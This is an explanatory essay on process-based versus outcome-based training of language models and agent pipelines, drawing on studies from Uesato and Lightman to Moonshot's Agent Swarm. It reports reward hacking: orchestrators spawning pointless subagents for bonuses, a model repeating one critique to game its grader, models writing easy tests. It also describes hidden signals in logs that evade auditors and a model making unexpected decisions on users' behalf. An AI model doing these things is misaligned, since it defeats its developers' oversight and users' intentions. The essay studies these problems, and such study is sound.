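| Imitating its own successful solutions | A vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating people's solutions | A vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitating its own successful solutions | Reward model trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating people's solutions | Reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating people's solutions | Reward model trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

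The two methods got almost the same number of answers right, and the outcome-based one needed only one to four tokens from people per question, compared with hundreds for a full solution. But its correct answers came from faulty working much more often. In one solution, the model worked out that a man uses six face masks a day, wrote that there are "2 days in a day", and multiplied by two to get 12, the right answer for two days. The trace figures are noisy because annotators checked only 200 solutions per model and often disagreed. The 19.8% could be as low as 7.9% if both annotators had to object, or as high as 31.7% if one objection was enough.

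The reward model trained only on final answers agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the model learned to recognise sound steps because this is easier than working out the answer. Reinforcement learning with this reward model, after imitation learning, reduced final-answer error to 12.7% and trace error to 3.4%. A version that treated each step as a separate episode, and chose steps using a reward model trained on step labels, did about equally well (12.9% and 3.8%).

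They warn that this result may not hold in other domains. In school mathematics a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer, so learning to predict answers teaches a model to check steps. If manipulating users raises their reported satisfaction, learning to predict satisfaction would instead teach the model to rate manipulative responses highly.

### Eight hundred thousand step labels

OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and far more feedback. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) paid people to label the steps of solutions by a model built on GPT-4. The labellers checked each solution up to its first wrong step and produced about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions, compared with 1,560 labelled solutions in Uesato and colleagues' study. One reward model learned to predict these labels, and another learned to predict whether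 a solution's final answer was right.

Lightman and colleagues had each reward model choose among many solutions to 500 test problems. The step-trained model chose correctly 78.2% of the time. The outcome-trained model did only slightly better than taking the most common answer, and it fell further behind the step-trained model as the number of solutions increased. On recent American science and mathematics exams, the step-trained model scored 72.9%, the outcome-trained model 63.8% and the most common answer 61.3%. The step-trained model scores a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct. Ten steps at 99% give about 0.90, and changing one of them to 30% lowers the score to about 0.27.

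The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so comparing them was not a fair test. The researchers therefore had the large step-trained model label solutions in place of humans, and trained small reward models on identical solutions. Step labels still gave better results at every quantity of data. They argue that most attempts at a hard problem contain a mistake, so the label "wrong" carries little information, whereas a step label shows where the mistake is. This also explains the earlier tie, since in their data a small amount of step labelling did about as well as a large amount of outcome labelling.

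OpenAI described the result as a "negative alignment tax". An alignment tax is the performance a developer gives up by choosing a safer method, and a negative one means the safer method also performs better. The company limited the claim to mathematics and said it was unknown how well the result would generalize to other fields.

Another limit is that the researchers never used either reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions. Their result shows that a reward model trained on step labels is better at judging finished solutions, but leaves open whether a model trained with it would solve more problems than one trained on answers. The step labels also depended partly on outcomes, because labellers knew the correct final answer and the researchers mostly gave them convincing solutions that ended in a wrong one.

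### Training on answers alone

*DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) provides part of the missing comparison. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and proper output format. This raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students, from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's score. DeepSeek gave the model no worked reasoning to imitate at this stage, and argues that imitation would have limited it to the level of its human examples.

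DeepSeek had tried process reward models and gave three reasons for dropping them:

1. In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as one step.
2. It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labels don't scale.
3. A learned reward model leads to reward hacking, and retraining it to keep up costs computing power and complicates the process.

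The first reason has less force in a factored pipeline, where the designer has already decided what the steps are. The second applies to any pipeline whose subtasks are hard for a reviewer to judge. The third counts against all learned judges, so DeepSeek also declined to use outcome reward models for reasoning tasks. A fixed rule that compares an answer with a known one performed better. This is strong evidence for training on checkable answers, but much weaker evidence that a model acting as judge should judge outcomes rather than steps. DeepSeek added that its failures with process reward models don't rule out using them to produce good reasoning models, and it found them useful for ranking finished answers.

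Its next model, DeepSeek-R1, gives a rough measure of how much performance is lost by making reasoning more readable. DeepSeek first trained it on a few thousand conversational examples to make its reasoning easier to follow, after which it scored 59.0% on AIME. DeepSeek attributes the low score to the small number of examples. Further reinforcement learning raised the score to 79.8%, slightly above R1-Zero's, but the finished model still scored lower than R1-Zero on graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.8%). A reward for keeping the reasoning in one language also slightly reduced performance.

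### A judge of steps that learns to judge answers

A reward model designed to judge steps can end up judging something else. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), working on Alibaba's Qwen models, compared three sources of step labels: Math-Shepherd's method of completing the solution from each step, a language model acting as judge, and human labellers.

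They tested how well each reward model picked one of eight solutions to a problem and how well it found the first wrong step in a solution. The second test is scored by F1, which is high only if the model both finds the errors in faulty solutions and accepts the correct ones.

| Reward model | Right answers, picking from eight | Finding the wrong step (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Labels from completions | 65.9% | 40.1 |
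| Labels from a language-model judge | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Labels from people | 64.9% | 56.5 |
| Completions and judge agree, large model | 69.3% | 78.3 |
| Trained on outcomes, large model | 68.9% | 38.9 |

In the first three rows, reward models that were better at finding mistakes were worse at picking right answers. A simple vote scored 66.2%, higher than all three. Solutions with right answers often contained wrong steps, especially on harder problems, so a model that judges steps strictly sometimes rejects a solution that the answer-only test would count as a success.

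Developers who tune process reward models on that test therefore push them towards judging answers. In several publicly released models, more than 40% of solutions got their lowest step score at the final step, which usually contains the answer. The reward models themselves have drifted, and their "step scores" now depend mostly on the result.

Zhang and colleagues trained a large model only on labels for which the completions and the judge agreed about where a solution went wrong. In the last two rows, this model beats the outcome-trained one by 0.4 points at picking answers and scores twice as high at finding the wrong step. Someone who wants only the answer would hardly notice the first gain, but the second would help a person repairing a pipeline.

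### Do outcomes carry less information?

Perhaps outcome-based training has to work with poorer data, and DeepSeek merely overcame this with scale. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that under certain conditions the data are not much poorer. They imagine $n$ recorded runs of a task with $H$ steps. The learner sees only the total reward $R$ of each run, and fits a reward for every step so that the fitted rewards add up to the totals:

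$$\hat r=\arg\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\sum_{(\tau,R)}\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H}r(s_h,a_h)-R\Big)^2$$

Here $\mathcal R$ is the set of reward functions under consideration, and $\tau$ is a run made of states $s_h$ and actions $a_h$. The learner then gives the fitted step rewards to any algorithm that needs step rewards. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in predicting a policy's average total reward is at most a constant times

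$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

The number $C$ measures coverage, the largest factor by which the policy takes an action in a given state more often than the recorded runs did. If $C$ and $\mathcal R$ stay the same, doubling the number of steps requires eight times as many runs for the same guarantee. The number of runs needed grows quickly with the number of steps, but not exponentially.

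Surprisingly, the recorded runs only need to cover single steps. Suppose there are ten steps with two options each, the choices don't affect later states, and the choices in the recorded runs are random. A given sequence of choices then appears in one of every 1,024 runs on average, but each option at each step appears in half of them. $C$ is therefore 2, whereas a cruder analysis based on whole runs would have needed 1,024.

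The proof assumes that the total is a sum of true step rewards, each depending only on the current state and action, and that $\mathcal R$ contains the true reward function. When a language model writes a long solution, the state is the whole text so far, so the same state rarely occurs twice. $C$ can then be as large as it would be for whole runs. A pipeline that passes only short messages from one component to the next may fit the assumption better, because the same messages recur.

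The theorem also doesn't show that the fitted step rewards are right. Adding 0.1 to the reward for every first step and subtracting it from every second step leaves all the totals unchanged, so different sets of step rewards can fit equally well. The theorem concerns how well a policy will do, and it doesn't guarantee that the fitted rewards can be used to find a faulty step. Its "process supervision" also differs from MONA's, since the learner still optimizes the total reward, with credit passing back from later steps.

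Math-Shepherd's labels estimate the chance of success after a step. In a second theorem, Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding this chance can lead to a worse policy, while rewarding the *advantage*, the chance after the step minus the average chance before it, is optimal. If a step cuts the chance of success from 0.9 to 0.8, the first reward is 0.8 and the advantage is −0.1. Jia and colleagues conclude that any remaining performance gap between process and outcome supervision probably comes from the algorithms.

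### When a right answer is not enough

Mathematical proofs and research reports have no short final answer to check against a key, so in 2025 and 2026 developers returned to grading such work in more detail. They used models to grade proofs and to mark answers against a rubric, which is a list of criteria.

Whether this counts as process-based training depends on what the grader reads and which components share the score. If the grader scores one component's proof without seeing what later components do with it, the training is process-based at the scale of the pipeline, even though all the lines of the proof share one score. If the grader scores the final summary of the iron-supplement review against a rubric and all 123 calls share that score, the training is outcome-based. That remains true if one criterion is whether the review left out studies that weren't randomised, because the summary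 could falsely claim that it did. Training would be process-based if each judging call had its own rubric and no credit passed between calls.

Having people grade each step is expensive. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes rewarding a language-model verifier only for correctly predicting whether a solution succeeded. The verifier reasons about the solution's steps before making its prediction. Attempts that judge the steps accurately should predict the result correctly more often, so training should strengthen accurate step-checking. The method deliberately uses an effect that Uesato and colleagues found by accident, and it depends on the same condition, that sound steps decide the outcome. In the earlier example of the reporter and the expert, a verifier rewarded for predicting the expert's verdict would learn the expert's tastes as well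 as how to judge the quality of the studies.

Models can also learn to game their graders. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model earned a process reward when its critiques resembled those written by people. When the reward counted only how many points from the human critiques it covered, the model wrote far too many critiques. When the reward also penalised irrelevant critiques, the model eventually learned to repeat a single one. The researchers could tell something was wrong because the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell. A developer who trains only on process lacks this second signal unless they also measure outcomes without rewarding them. *VeriGate* (2026) likewise warns that models trained directly on process reward models can exploit flaws in them without reasoning any better.

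One response is to replace the learned judge with a program. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) checks each step of a program against a "contract" derived from the step's declared input and output types. These checks need no human labels and can be exhaustive when they concern only structure. In the iron review, such a check could confirm that a judging call returned "yes" or "no", but it could hardly confirm that a "yes" was correct. The same paper notes a harder problem for agents that act over many steps. It is often unclear whether a single action was correct, so developers estimate this from the final outcome, which turns the step labels back into outcome labels.

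### Where outcomes are slow or missing

Stuhlmüller and Byun expect process-based training to perform better where outcomes arrive late or can't be measured, as in long-range forecasting and policy. Their case for it does not depend on how it performs in mathematics. Uesato and colleagues similarly recommend outcome-based training when a reliable and complete measure exists, and process-based training otherwise.

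DeepSeek's practice supports the first half of that claim. For tasks such as writing, where it had no reliable signal, it had people prepare examples for the model to imitate and ran reinforcement learning for only hundreds of steps. It calls scaling up pure reinforcement learning on such tasks an open challenge. So the method that did so well on competition mathematics doesn't necessarily perform best on other tasks.

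Outcome-based training is practical for some forecasting questions but not others. Many questions resolve within months, and developers can also train on questions whose answers are already known, provided the model hasn't seen them. But outcomes are noisy, so it takes many questions to identify the better of two similar forecasters. Suppose an event of a certain kind happens 70% of the time, and one forecaster always says 70% while another says 60%. The usual penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0). On average, the better forecaster's penalty is only 0.01 lower per question, and it takes about 340 resolved questions for that gap to reach twice its standard error. Developers can collect that many about next month's economic figures but not about the 2040s, so for long-range questions they need someone to judge the reasoning.

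For policy, the lack of outcomes also makes the judges less reliable. The librarian in the iron review learned from years of searches, but an expert who judges the steps of a fifty-year climate or pension plan has had no comparable feedback, and other experts may dispute the standards. Process-based training can still teach a model what careful people think good work looks like, but nobody can say how good that work is. Process-based training has the clearest advantage where the final result is hard to measure but the steps have settled standards, as in the iron review.

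None of the comparisons above directly tests whether process-based training gives better long-range advice. Proving that it does would require knowing how the advice turned out, and process-based training is attractive here because that information is missing. Researchers could partly test the claim on old forecasting questions by hiding the answers during training and using them only to score the finished systems.

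### Good moves that no overseer would approve

Where outcomes can be measured, the most serious objection to process-based training is that it limits a system to what its overseers can recognise as good. Ngo raised this objection to approving AlphaGo's moves in advance, and Byrnes thinks the loss in performance may be too great to accept. Byrnes's example is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Professional commentators at first took the move for a mistake and later admired it. A strong player asked to approve moves in advance would probably have rejected it, and a program trained on that player's approval would have learned not to play it.

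Suppose the overseer gives a conventional move a 52% chance of winning and the strange move 48%, when the strange move's true chance is 60%. Approval-based training would favour the conventional move and lose the strange move's advantage. Training on wins would find the better move even if no one understood why it was better. Uesato and colleagues make the same point about computer chips. Developers can optimise a layout on its measured power use and area, but judging each design choice would take detailed expert knowledge. They conclude that process-based methods can compete in general only if human understanding improves, for example through training, expert help, or the kind of AI assistance that amplification and debate aim to provide.

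The loss needn't be permanent. After a surprising move wins, players can work out why it succeeded and approve similar moves in future. But this is slow, and it works only for ideas that people can come to understand. If the overseer instead approves whatever has won before, without knowing why, the training again depends on outcomes, though indirectly.

How much this matters also depends on whether the measured outcome is the one developers want. AlphaGo's developers wanted it to win at Go, and a win is easy to measure. In the MONA coding experiment, by contrast, a model could raise its score by writing easy tests, and the MONA model wrote the better programs. Process-based training can therefore lead to better true performance when optimization makes the measure unreliable, though the main evidence comes from a deliberately weakened model.

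Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA has a drawback, because an agent trained on approval can look only as far ahead as its overseer can. They would use MONA only once people can no longer catch the reward hacks of ordinary reinforcement learning, and they thought developers had not reached that point in early 2025.

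## What developers do under commercial pressure

Developers who can still catch most reward hacks have an incentive to train on outcomes, since this improves the product on whatever its buyers measure. Stuhlmüller and Byun expected this in 2022. Near the end of their essay for Ought, they describe process-based and outcome-based training as two "attractors", meaning states that a system tends to return to once it is near them, and ask which one the field will settle in.

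### Two attractors

Developers can almost always improve a pipeline's score on a global metric by training all its parts on that metric, and the better score gives them no reason to undo the change. Stuhlmüller and Byun expected that developers would eventually face strong pressure to train most digital systems this way, but that the pressure would be weaker if process-based systems became good.

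Stuhlmüller and Byun also imagine the opposite case, an advanced process-based system that polices itself. Suppose one part of the iron-supplement review proposes adjusting the weights of the judging calls because users then rate the summaries higher. An evaluator elsewhere in the system has to review the proposal and its reasons before anything changes. It rejects the proposal because the judging calls would no longer have a role that makes sense apart from users' ratings. Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that this attractor looks much narrower than the outcome-based one. It protects one system at a time, and it needs a fairly sharp line between components that have a clear role and components that don't. A judging call that gives a little extra credit to famous journals would be hard to classify.

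Ivan Vendrov agreed that such an evaluator would keep the components local, but asked why the people who maintain the system would install one when they face strong pressure to optimise end-to-end. This is a good objection, because an evaluator can enforce a rule only for as long as those people want it enforced.

Vendrov thought modular systems might win for a different reason, which is cost. A company building a robot arm could train one network to go straight from camera images to motor commands. Or it could connect a generic vision network to a generic action network, with a shared way of representing objects in between. Many other companies can use the same generic networks and share the cost of training them. Suppose the generic networks cost $F$ to train and $N$ applications share them, a purpose-built network costs $E$, and the modular arm costs $d$ more each time it runs. Over $Q$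 runs, the modular design is cheaper if

$$\frac{F}{N}+dQ<E$$

Suppose a set of modules costs $10 million, shared equally by 100 applications, while a purpose-built network for one application costs $2 million. If the modules cost one cent more per run, they are cheaper for each application for up to 190 million runs. Vendrov likewise limited his argument to markets where training costs more than running the finished system.

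Cheap modules would keep the components separate, but would not necessarily preserve local supervision. The maker of the vision network may have trained it on anything, and the company that buys it can still tune the action network on how often the arm drops things.

At the time, Stuhlmüller and Byun judged process-based systems to be ahead, since most software used little machine learning and used it only for small steps such as ranking or predictive search. They also knew that end-to-end systems had replaced structured ones in computer vision and language processing. They thought DeepMind and OpenAI had better infrastructure for reinforcement learning on outcomes than for collecting feedback on steps, and that researchers there preferred outcome-based training even where it worked worse.

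### How Moonshot trained an orchestrator

The best public evidence about a commercial multi-agent system comes from Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models. Its Agent Swarm, introduced with Kimi K2.5, uses an orchestrator that divides a task among subagents working in parallel. Zhang calls Agent Swarm the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator among the systems in the May 2026 survey.

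When the orchestrator produces solution $y$ to task $x$, its reward is

$$r(x,y)=\lambda_1\,r_{\text{parallel}}+\lambda_2\,r_{\text{finish}}+r_{\text{perf}}(x,y)$$

The first term is a bonus for starting subagents, which Moonshot added because an orchestrator in training tends to do everything itself. But an orchestrator can collect that bonus by starting many subagents without dividing the task in any meaningful way, which Moonshot treats as reward hacking. The second term, a bonus for subtasks that the subagents complete, is meant to prevent this. The last term scores the final result. Moonshot lowers both $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero over the course of training.

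Suppose, with invented numbers, that an orchestrator gets 60% of answers right when it works alone and 50% when it splits its tasks, because it hasn't yet learned to split well. If the bonus weights are $\lambda_1=\lambda_2=0.1$ and both bonuses are at their maximum of 1, splitting gets an average reward of 0.70 and working alone gets 0.60, so training favours splitting. By the time the bonuses are gone, the orchestrator has had practice, and it keeps splitting only where that gives better results.

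An orchestrator could earn both bonuses by handing out many easy subtasks, whether or not the subtasks made sense to a reader, so neither bonus resembles a reviewer's mark. In the end only the final result counts, which makes this outcome-based training of one component.

Moonshot froze the subagents while training the orchestrator because it expected that training them all together would be unstable, with no clear way to assign credit. A final answer can be correct even if some subagents failed, or wrong even if some succeeded. Moonshot's reasons were about engineering and did not include readability. The frozen subagents were saved intermediate versions of Moonshot's own model, which it trains on reasoning and agentic tasks by rewarding correct results, so they weren't products of process-based training either. Moonshot started the orchestrator with small subagents, because they take less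 compute to run, and later moved to larger ones.

The company also limits how long a run may take, counting only the slowest subagent in each stage:

$$\text{CriticalSteps}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(S^{(t)}_{\text{main}}+\max_i S^{(t)}_{\text{sub},i}\Big)$$

Here $S^{(t)}_{\text{main}}$ is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage $t$, and $S^{(t)}_{\text{sub},i}$ is the number that subagent $i$ takes. Suppose the orchestrator takes one step and forty subagents each read one paper for the iron review, 39 of them in 12 steps and one in 60. The stage then counts as 61 steps instead of 529. This count favors dividing the long paper between two subagents. That is harmless if someone can judge the halves separately, but the risk of bias in a trial may depend on a method described in one half and a result reported in the other. The budget rewards even branches, whether or not they are independent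 in the sense that premise 1 requires.

### From K2.5 to K3

Moonshot reports that K2.5 could run up to 100 subagents over 1,500 coordinated steps, and that its successor, K2.6, could run up to 300 over 4,000. Zhang treats these figures as a claim about deployment that outsiders haven't reproduced. The training design seems to have stayed the same. Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* compares the swarm to a football team in which the players are frozen and only the coach learns.

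Kimi K3 followed in July 2026. Kimi (2026) describes it using more than twenty subagents at once to analyse 391 gravitational-wave events, but doesn't explain how Moonshot trained it to coordinate them. The abstract of the technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), names reinforcement learning as a main part of the later training. According to separate research notes on the release, also titled *Kimi K3*, the company used reinforcement learning to train nine specialist models, each for a combination of subject area and effort level, and then trained a single model to imitate all nine. The single model would also pick up any bad habits that the nine had learned from reinforcement learning.

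Two of the limitations Kimi lists for K3 bear on Vendrov's argument and on premise 2. K3 was trained with its earlier thinking always in its context, so its output can become highly unstable if the surrounding software drops that thinking or a user switches to K3 halfway through a session with another model. K3 is therefore a poor fit for anything like Ought's workspaces, where strangers continued each other's work. It is also less interchangeable as a module because it works badly with another model's notes.

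The other limitation is what the company calls excessive proactiveness. Because K3's training emphasised long and difficult tasks, the model may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when it meets a small problem or an unclear request. The company doesn't say whether the reward or the choice of tasks caused this. It advises customers to write stricter limits into their instructions to the model.

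Cost also pushes developers to shorten a model's output. Moonshot's Toggle method estimates a length budget for each problem from the model's own correct answers. Training then alternates between phases in which an over-long answer earns no reward, provided the model already solves that problem often enough, and phases in which length doesn't matter. On an earlier Kimi model, this cut output by 25–30% with almost no loss of performance, and the model repeated its checks and routine calculations much less often. Some of the deleted checks were waste, but others might have helped a person follow the reasoning. At K3's listed price of 15 dollars per million output tokens, a swarm that writes 30 million tokens costs 450 dollars, so a 25% cut would save more than 110 dollars a run.

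### Trained orchestrators in research

University groups have converged on much the same design. *E3-ORCH* (Liu, Luo et al., 2026) trains an orchestrator and keeps the executors, the models that do the subtasks, frozen. The orchestrator sets an intermediate objective, or milestone, plans the subtasks needed to reach it, assigns each to an executor, reads the results and sets the next milestone. Its prompt specifies concrete, independently verifiable milestones, so the log of a run should read like a sensible project plan.

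The reward doesn't depend on anyone verifying them. To score a milestone, the researchers return to that point in the run, let the work continue several times and count how often the final answer is correct. With $k$ successes in $n$ continuations, the reward for performance is

$$R_{\text{perf}}=1-\frac{B(k+1,\;2n-k+2)}{B(k+1,\;n-k+1)}$$

where $B$ is the beta function. This is the probability that the milestone's true success rate is higher than that of a milestone that failed all $n$ times, if one starts out considering every rate equally likely. Four successes in four give 0.996, one in one gives 0.83, and none in four gives 0.5, so the formula rewards both success and the amount of evidence for it.

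As with Math-Shepherd's step labels, a misleading milestone that happens to lead the executors to the right answer gets the same reward as a sound one. A separate reward checks that each plan has the required fields, contains no circular dependencies, names executors that exist and runs to the end. Those checks are local, but a plan can pass all of them and still make no sense.

On seven benchmarks covering mathematics, simulated household tasks and research questions, the method beat the strongest alternatives by 0.7 to 3.8 points and was 1.16 to 1.59 times as efficient.

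Yuan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Small Model as Master Orchestrator*, used a 4-billion-parameter model to direct several larger ones. The reward for a whole run was the unweighted sum of four scores, each between 0 and 1, for a correct answer, a valid format, variety in its calls and economy. A wrong answer in the valid format, reached within budget and with plenty of parallel calls, therefore scores 3, while a correct answer reached by a long series of single calls at more than twice the budget scores 2. Moonshot avoids this problem by fading out its bonuses.

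Both orchestrators also worked with executors they weren't trained with. This is mild evidence against the worst kind of drift, a private code between an orchestrator and its executors, because such a code shouldn't work with new executors. The orchestrators could still be writing requests that any competent model would follow but that misdescribe the job to a human reader, and neither group tested for this.

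### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclose

OpenAI has said that it trained deep research, the research assistant it launched in February 2025, end-to-end with reinforcement learning on hard browsing and reasoning tasks. "End-to-end" here means training one model across a long run of searches, rather than training a pipeline of several components. If such a model did the iron review, it would clarify the question, search, judge the studies and summarise them in a single run, and rewarding the report would also train how the model writes each query. Stuhlmüller and Byun saw this approach in WebGPT's searches, and here it would cover the whole task. The user still gets a list of sources to check, but there may be no separate judgement of each study for a reviewer to grade.

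Coding products look more like pipelines. OpenAI presents its Codex app as a command centre for software agents that work in parallel, and Anthropic's Claude Code comes with subagents and lets customers define their own. Anthropic has also described sixteen copies of Claude jointly building a C compiler. Zhang notes that such material documents how the products run but does not disclose whether the companies train the coordination itself by reinforcement learning. OpenAI did say, when it launched Codex in 2025, that it had trained the first underlying model with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks. A strong model trained individually on outcomes could coordinate subagents competently without any training as a team.

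Liu and colleagues count Claude Code's agent teams and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra among the advanced systems that let a model direct other models, but they write that existing orchestrators still depend largely on hand-written logic and prompts. If so, much of the commercial structure around these models is still written by people and readable by them. This is especially true of subagents that customers define. When a customer writes "check each changed file for security problems", the role exists in plain words before any training on it. The vendor can't tune that role in advance, so it can only train its models on many similar ones.

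### Two entries out of eighty-four

Zhang's survey offers the only count of how researchers reward teams of language-model agents. It covers 84 works, of which 42 are reinforcement learning methods. The rest are mostly benchmarks, older theory and a few industrial systems. Zhang sorted the rewards into eight families:

| Reward family | Entries |
|---|---|
| Hybrid, a mixture of signals | 15 |
| Shared by the whole team | 10 |
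| Orchestration, such as the speed-up from parallel work | 7 |
| From a verifier | 6 |
| Individual to each agent | 4 |
| From debate between agents | 4 |
| Tied to a role | 3 |
| Process | 2 |
| No reward family assigned | 33 |

Two of 84 slightly understates the share of process rewards, since 33 entries have no reward label. Among the 51 that do, process rewards make up about 4%. Some of the fifteen hybrids may also include scores for individual steps. But a process label doesn't guarantee that the training is process-based in the strict sense, because credit from later steps may still flow back to earlier ones.

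Zhang chose the works by following citations and searching for terms such as "multi-agent" and "reinforcement learning", then tagged them by hand without a second person to check the labels, and warns against reading the counts as estimates for the whole field. These search terms would also miss some process-based training. A company that trained each judging step of a literature review on its own reviewers' corrections would be doing ordinary supervised learning on several small tasks, and would have no reason to call it multi-agent reinforcement learning. The survey therefore shows that people who train agent teams with reinforcement learning seldom reward process alone, but not how many pipelines have locally trained parts.

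### Pipelines built from models that nobody retrains

A developer can also buy finished models and work only on the structure around them. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as orchestrators of a fixed pool of subagents on eight kinds of task, without any training. The orchestrator couldn't use tools, answer by itself or see the whole task. With GPT-5.4 as orchestrator, the average score was 50.5, compared with 24.4 for the best model from the pool working alone.

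Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with a reward for parallel work, and K2.5 ran more subagents at once than any other model in the test. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran slightly fewer and saved at least as much time. K2.5 came ninth of the ten models on average score, though it did comparatively well on tasks that required choosing and instructing subagents. The models differ in general ability, and the test software wasn't Moonshot's own, so these results don't show that the reward was a mistake. They are consistent with the worry that such a reward teaches models to run subagents in parallel even when it doesn't help.

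Most models were worst at combining what the subagents sent back. The newer Kimi K3.1 Pro had related trouble in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), where teammates with different facts had to choose a landing zone for a jet. It correctly used its own information to rule out one zone, but then agreed to a teammate's suggestion of another without asking for the missing fact, and the jet went to a flooded runway. It failed all six runs, although it chose the right zone when it had all the facts itself. A reviewer who checked only whether its message was accurate would have found little wrong. Marking each agent's work separately would catch the failure only if the agent's role included asking for missing information.

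Some developers deal with weak combination by writing rules. *ArcticSwarm* (2026) describes software that assigns each subagent its role and tools, turns idle subagents into reviewers, and withholds the tool for submitting the final report until certain conditions are met. An audit then checks the report, and the orchestrator has to take another turn if the audit finds two or more unsupported claims or one contradicted claim. A person can read these rules and know exactly what they require. However, the reviewers are less independent than those Ought had in mind, because each one keeps the record of its earlier work on the same question.

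In one experiment in *SwarmResearch* (2026), the orchestrator, a Claude model, could choose which earlier solution a new subagent should build on but could not write it any instructions. The subagents ran on a model from a different company, MiniMax. Restricting the orchestrator's output this way leaves little room for hidden messages, just as a plain "yes" or "no" protects the judging calls in the iron review. Vendrov predicted this mixing of vendors. Someone can connect generic models from competing companies at little expense, and neither company can train the pair end-to-end.

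Developers can improve such a pipeline without changing any model weights. Gao and colleagues extracted from past runs a set of written skills, tricks and descriptions of what each model is good at, and put them in the orchestrator's prompt. This consistently raised scores on several tasks. These notes have the same strengths and weaknesses as the examples that DSPy picks.

### Pressures in the other direction

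Reward hacking costs developers money, but so far they have mostly responded by repairing the outcome reward rather than switching to process-based training. Moonshot added a bonus for finished subtasks to stop its orchestrator from starting pointless subagents, and it uses several scoring guides for open-ended work so that its models can't adapt to the quirks of one. As long as such fixes work, they cost less than paying people to judge every step. The MONA paper also recommends roughly this approach for current systems.

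Serious incidents put more pressure on developers, since an agent that goes beyond its task in the real world can do damage that a patch won't undo. Stuhlmüller and Byun hoped that trouble with early advanced systems would make the case for supervising process clear, and that people would then switch for the most important uses, provided that someone knew by then how to build competitive process-based systems. If a company halts a training run after an incident and has no tested way to train equally capable agents on process, it will probably resume after tightening the agents' access, adding monitors, or making some other change that leaves the reward as it was.

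Ought suggested that future rules modelled on algorithmic transparency laws might strengthen process-based systems. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, will require makers of high-risk systems to build in automatic logging and make human oversight possible. Such rules favour pipelines over single opaque models because auditors can use a pipeline's intermediate outputs. But an orchestrator trained entirely on outcomes also leaves a log, and a log can look acceptable while carrying a hidden signal, as the rewritten loan applications did. A rule would affect how developers train pipelines only if it required tests, such as changing an input and rerunning the pipeline, or required developers to disclose what they rewarded.

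Some customers need to check a pipeline's steps as well as its answer. A medical reviewer has to justify leaving out a study, so a summary with no visible screening is of little use to her, however accurate it is. Ought chose literature review as its central case because it expected that only a good process would produce correct answers there, and its spin-off company, Elicit, grew out of that work. This demand gives a company like Elicit a commercial reason to show the passage behind each judgement, but it doesn't by itself determine how the company trains its models. The company could tune the whole pipeline on users' ratings and still display every intermediate step, and customers would notice only if they compared enough of the steps with the studies. Customers who make that comparison and report wrong steps are in effect supplying process feedback.

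Developers use scores from model judges to train on work with no measurable outcome, where process-based training should win by default. Ought's examples of such work included institutional planning and AI alignment research. For general tasks, Moonshot uses models to score a response or an agent's run for helpfulness, relevance, appropriate detail and the appearance of what it produced. Its swarm page shows twenty "writers" composing alternative endings to *The Three-Body Problem*, which a judge could score even though there is no correct ending. Such a judge scores a plan without waiting to see how it works in the world, which removes one danger, but it can still give a single score to a long run of actions. It would also reward a fifty-year pension plan for looking good when finished. A person would learn more about whether to trust the plan by grading its demographic assumptions, returns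 and arithmetic separately.

### How far the matter is settled

Developers now mostly train the underlying language models on outcomes wherever a program can check the answer. DeepSeek showed that this works with rule-based rewards, and Moonshot uses the same kind of reward. Developers still use imitation, and they use judges for open-ended work, but a company that refused outcome-based reinforcement learning on mathematics and code would give up a large, well-documented gain. Anyone who builds a pipeline today therefore starts with components already trained on outcomes. The safety argument for process-based training has to apply to later training, as it did for the Gemini model used in MONA.

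Joint training of agent teams is less settled than the volume of research suggests. Ten entries in Zhang's survey give a whole team a shared reward, but Moonshot, the one company that has explained its method in detail, trained only the orchestrator and kept the subagents frozen because credit is hard to assign. That obstacle is technical, and research like that of Liu and colleagues is removing it. Once developers can estimate each subagent's contribution with little compute, freezing the subagents will reduce performance, and companies with no other reason to freeze them will probably stop. OpenAI and Anthropic may already have trained their models to work together. Stuhlmüller and Byun's first attractor looks strongest for jointly trained teams.

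The choice between process-based and outcome-based training is still open for the many pipelines assembled from fixed models. A builder who rents a model can retrain its weights end-to-end only if the vendor offers a tuning service, so the components keep the meanings the prompts give them unless someone optimises the prompts on outcomes. Ought's essay describes a useful compromise. A search engine could break the question "Is this result trustworthy?" into readable parts, such as whether the author is an expert in the field, train a small model on each, and use people's ratings only to fit the weights that combine the parts into a ranking. In the iron review, the reviewers would handle the judging calls, and users' ratings would decide how much a small sample should count against a study. The builder gives up some performance and has to pay the reviewers, but a reader who disagrees with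 the ranking can look up the weight on sample size and change it.
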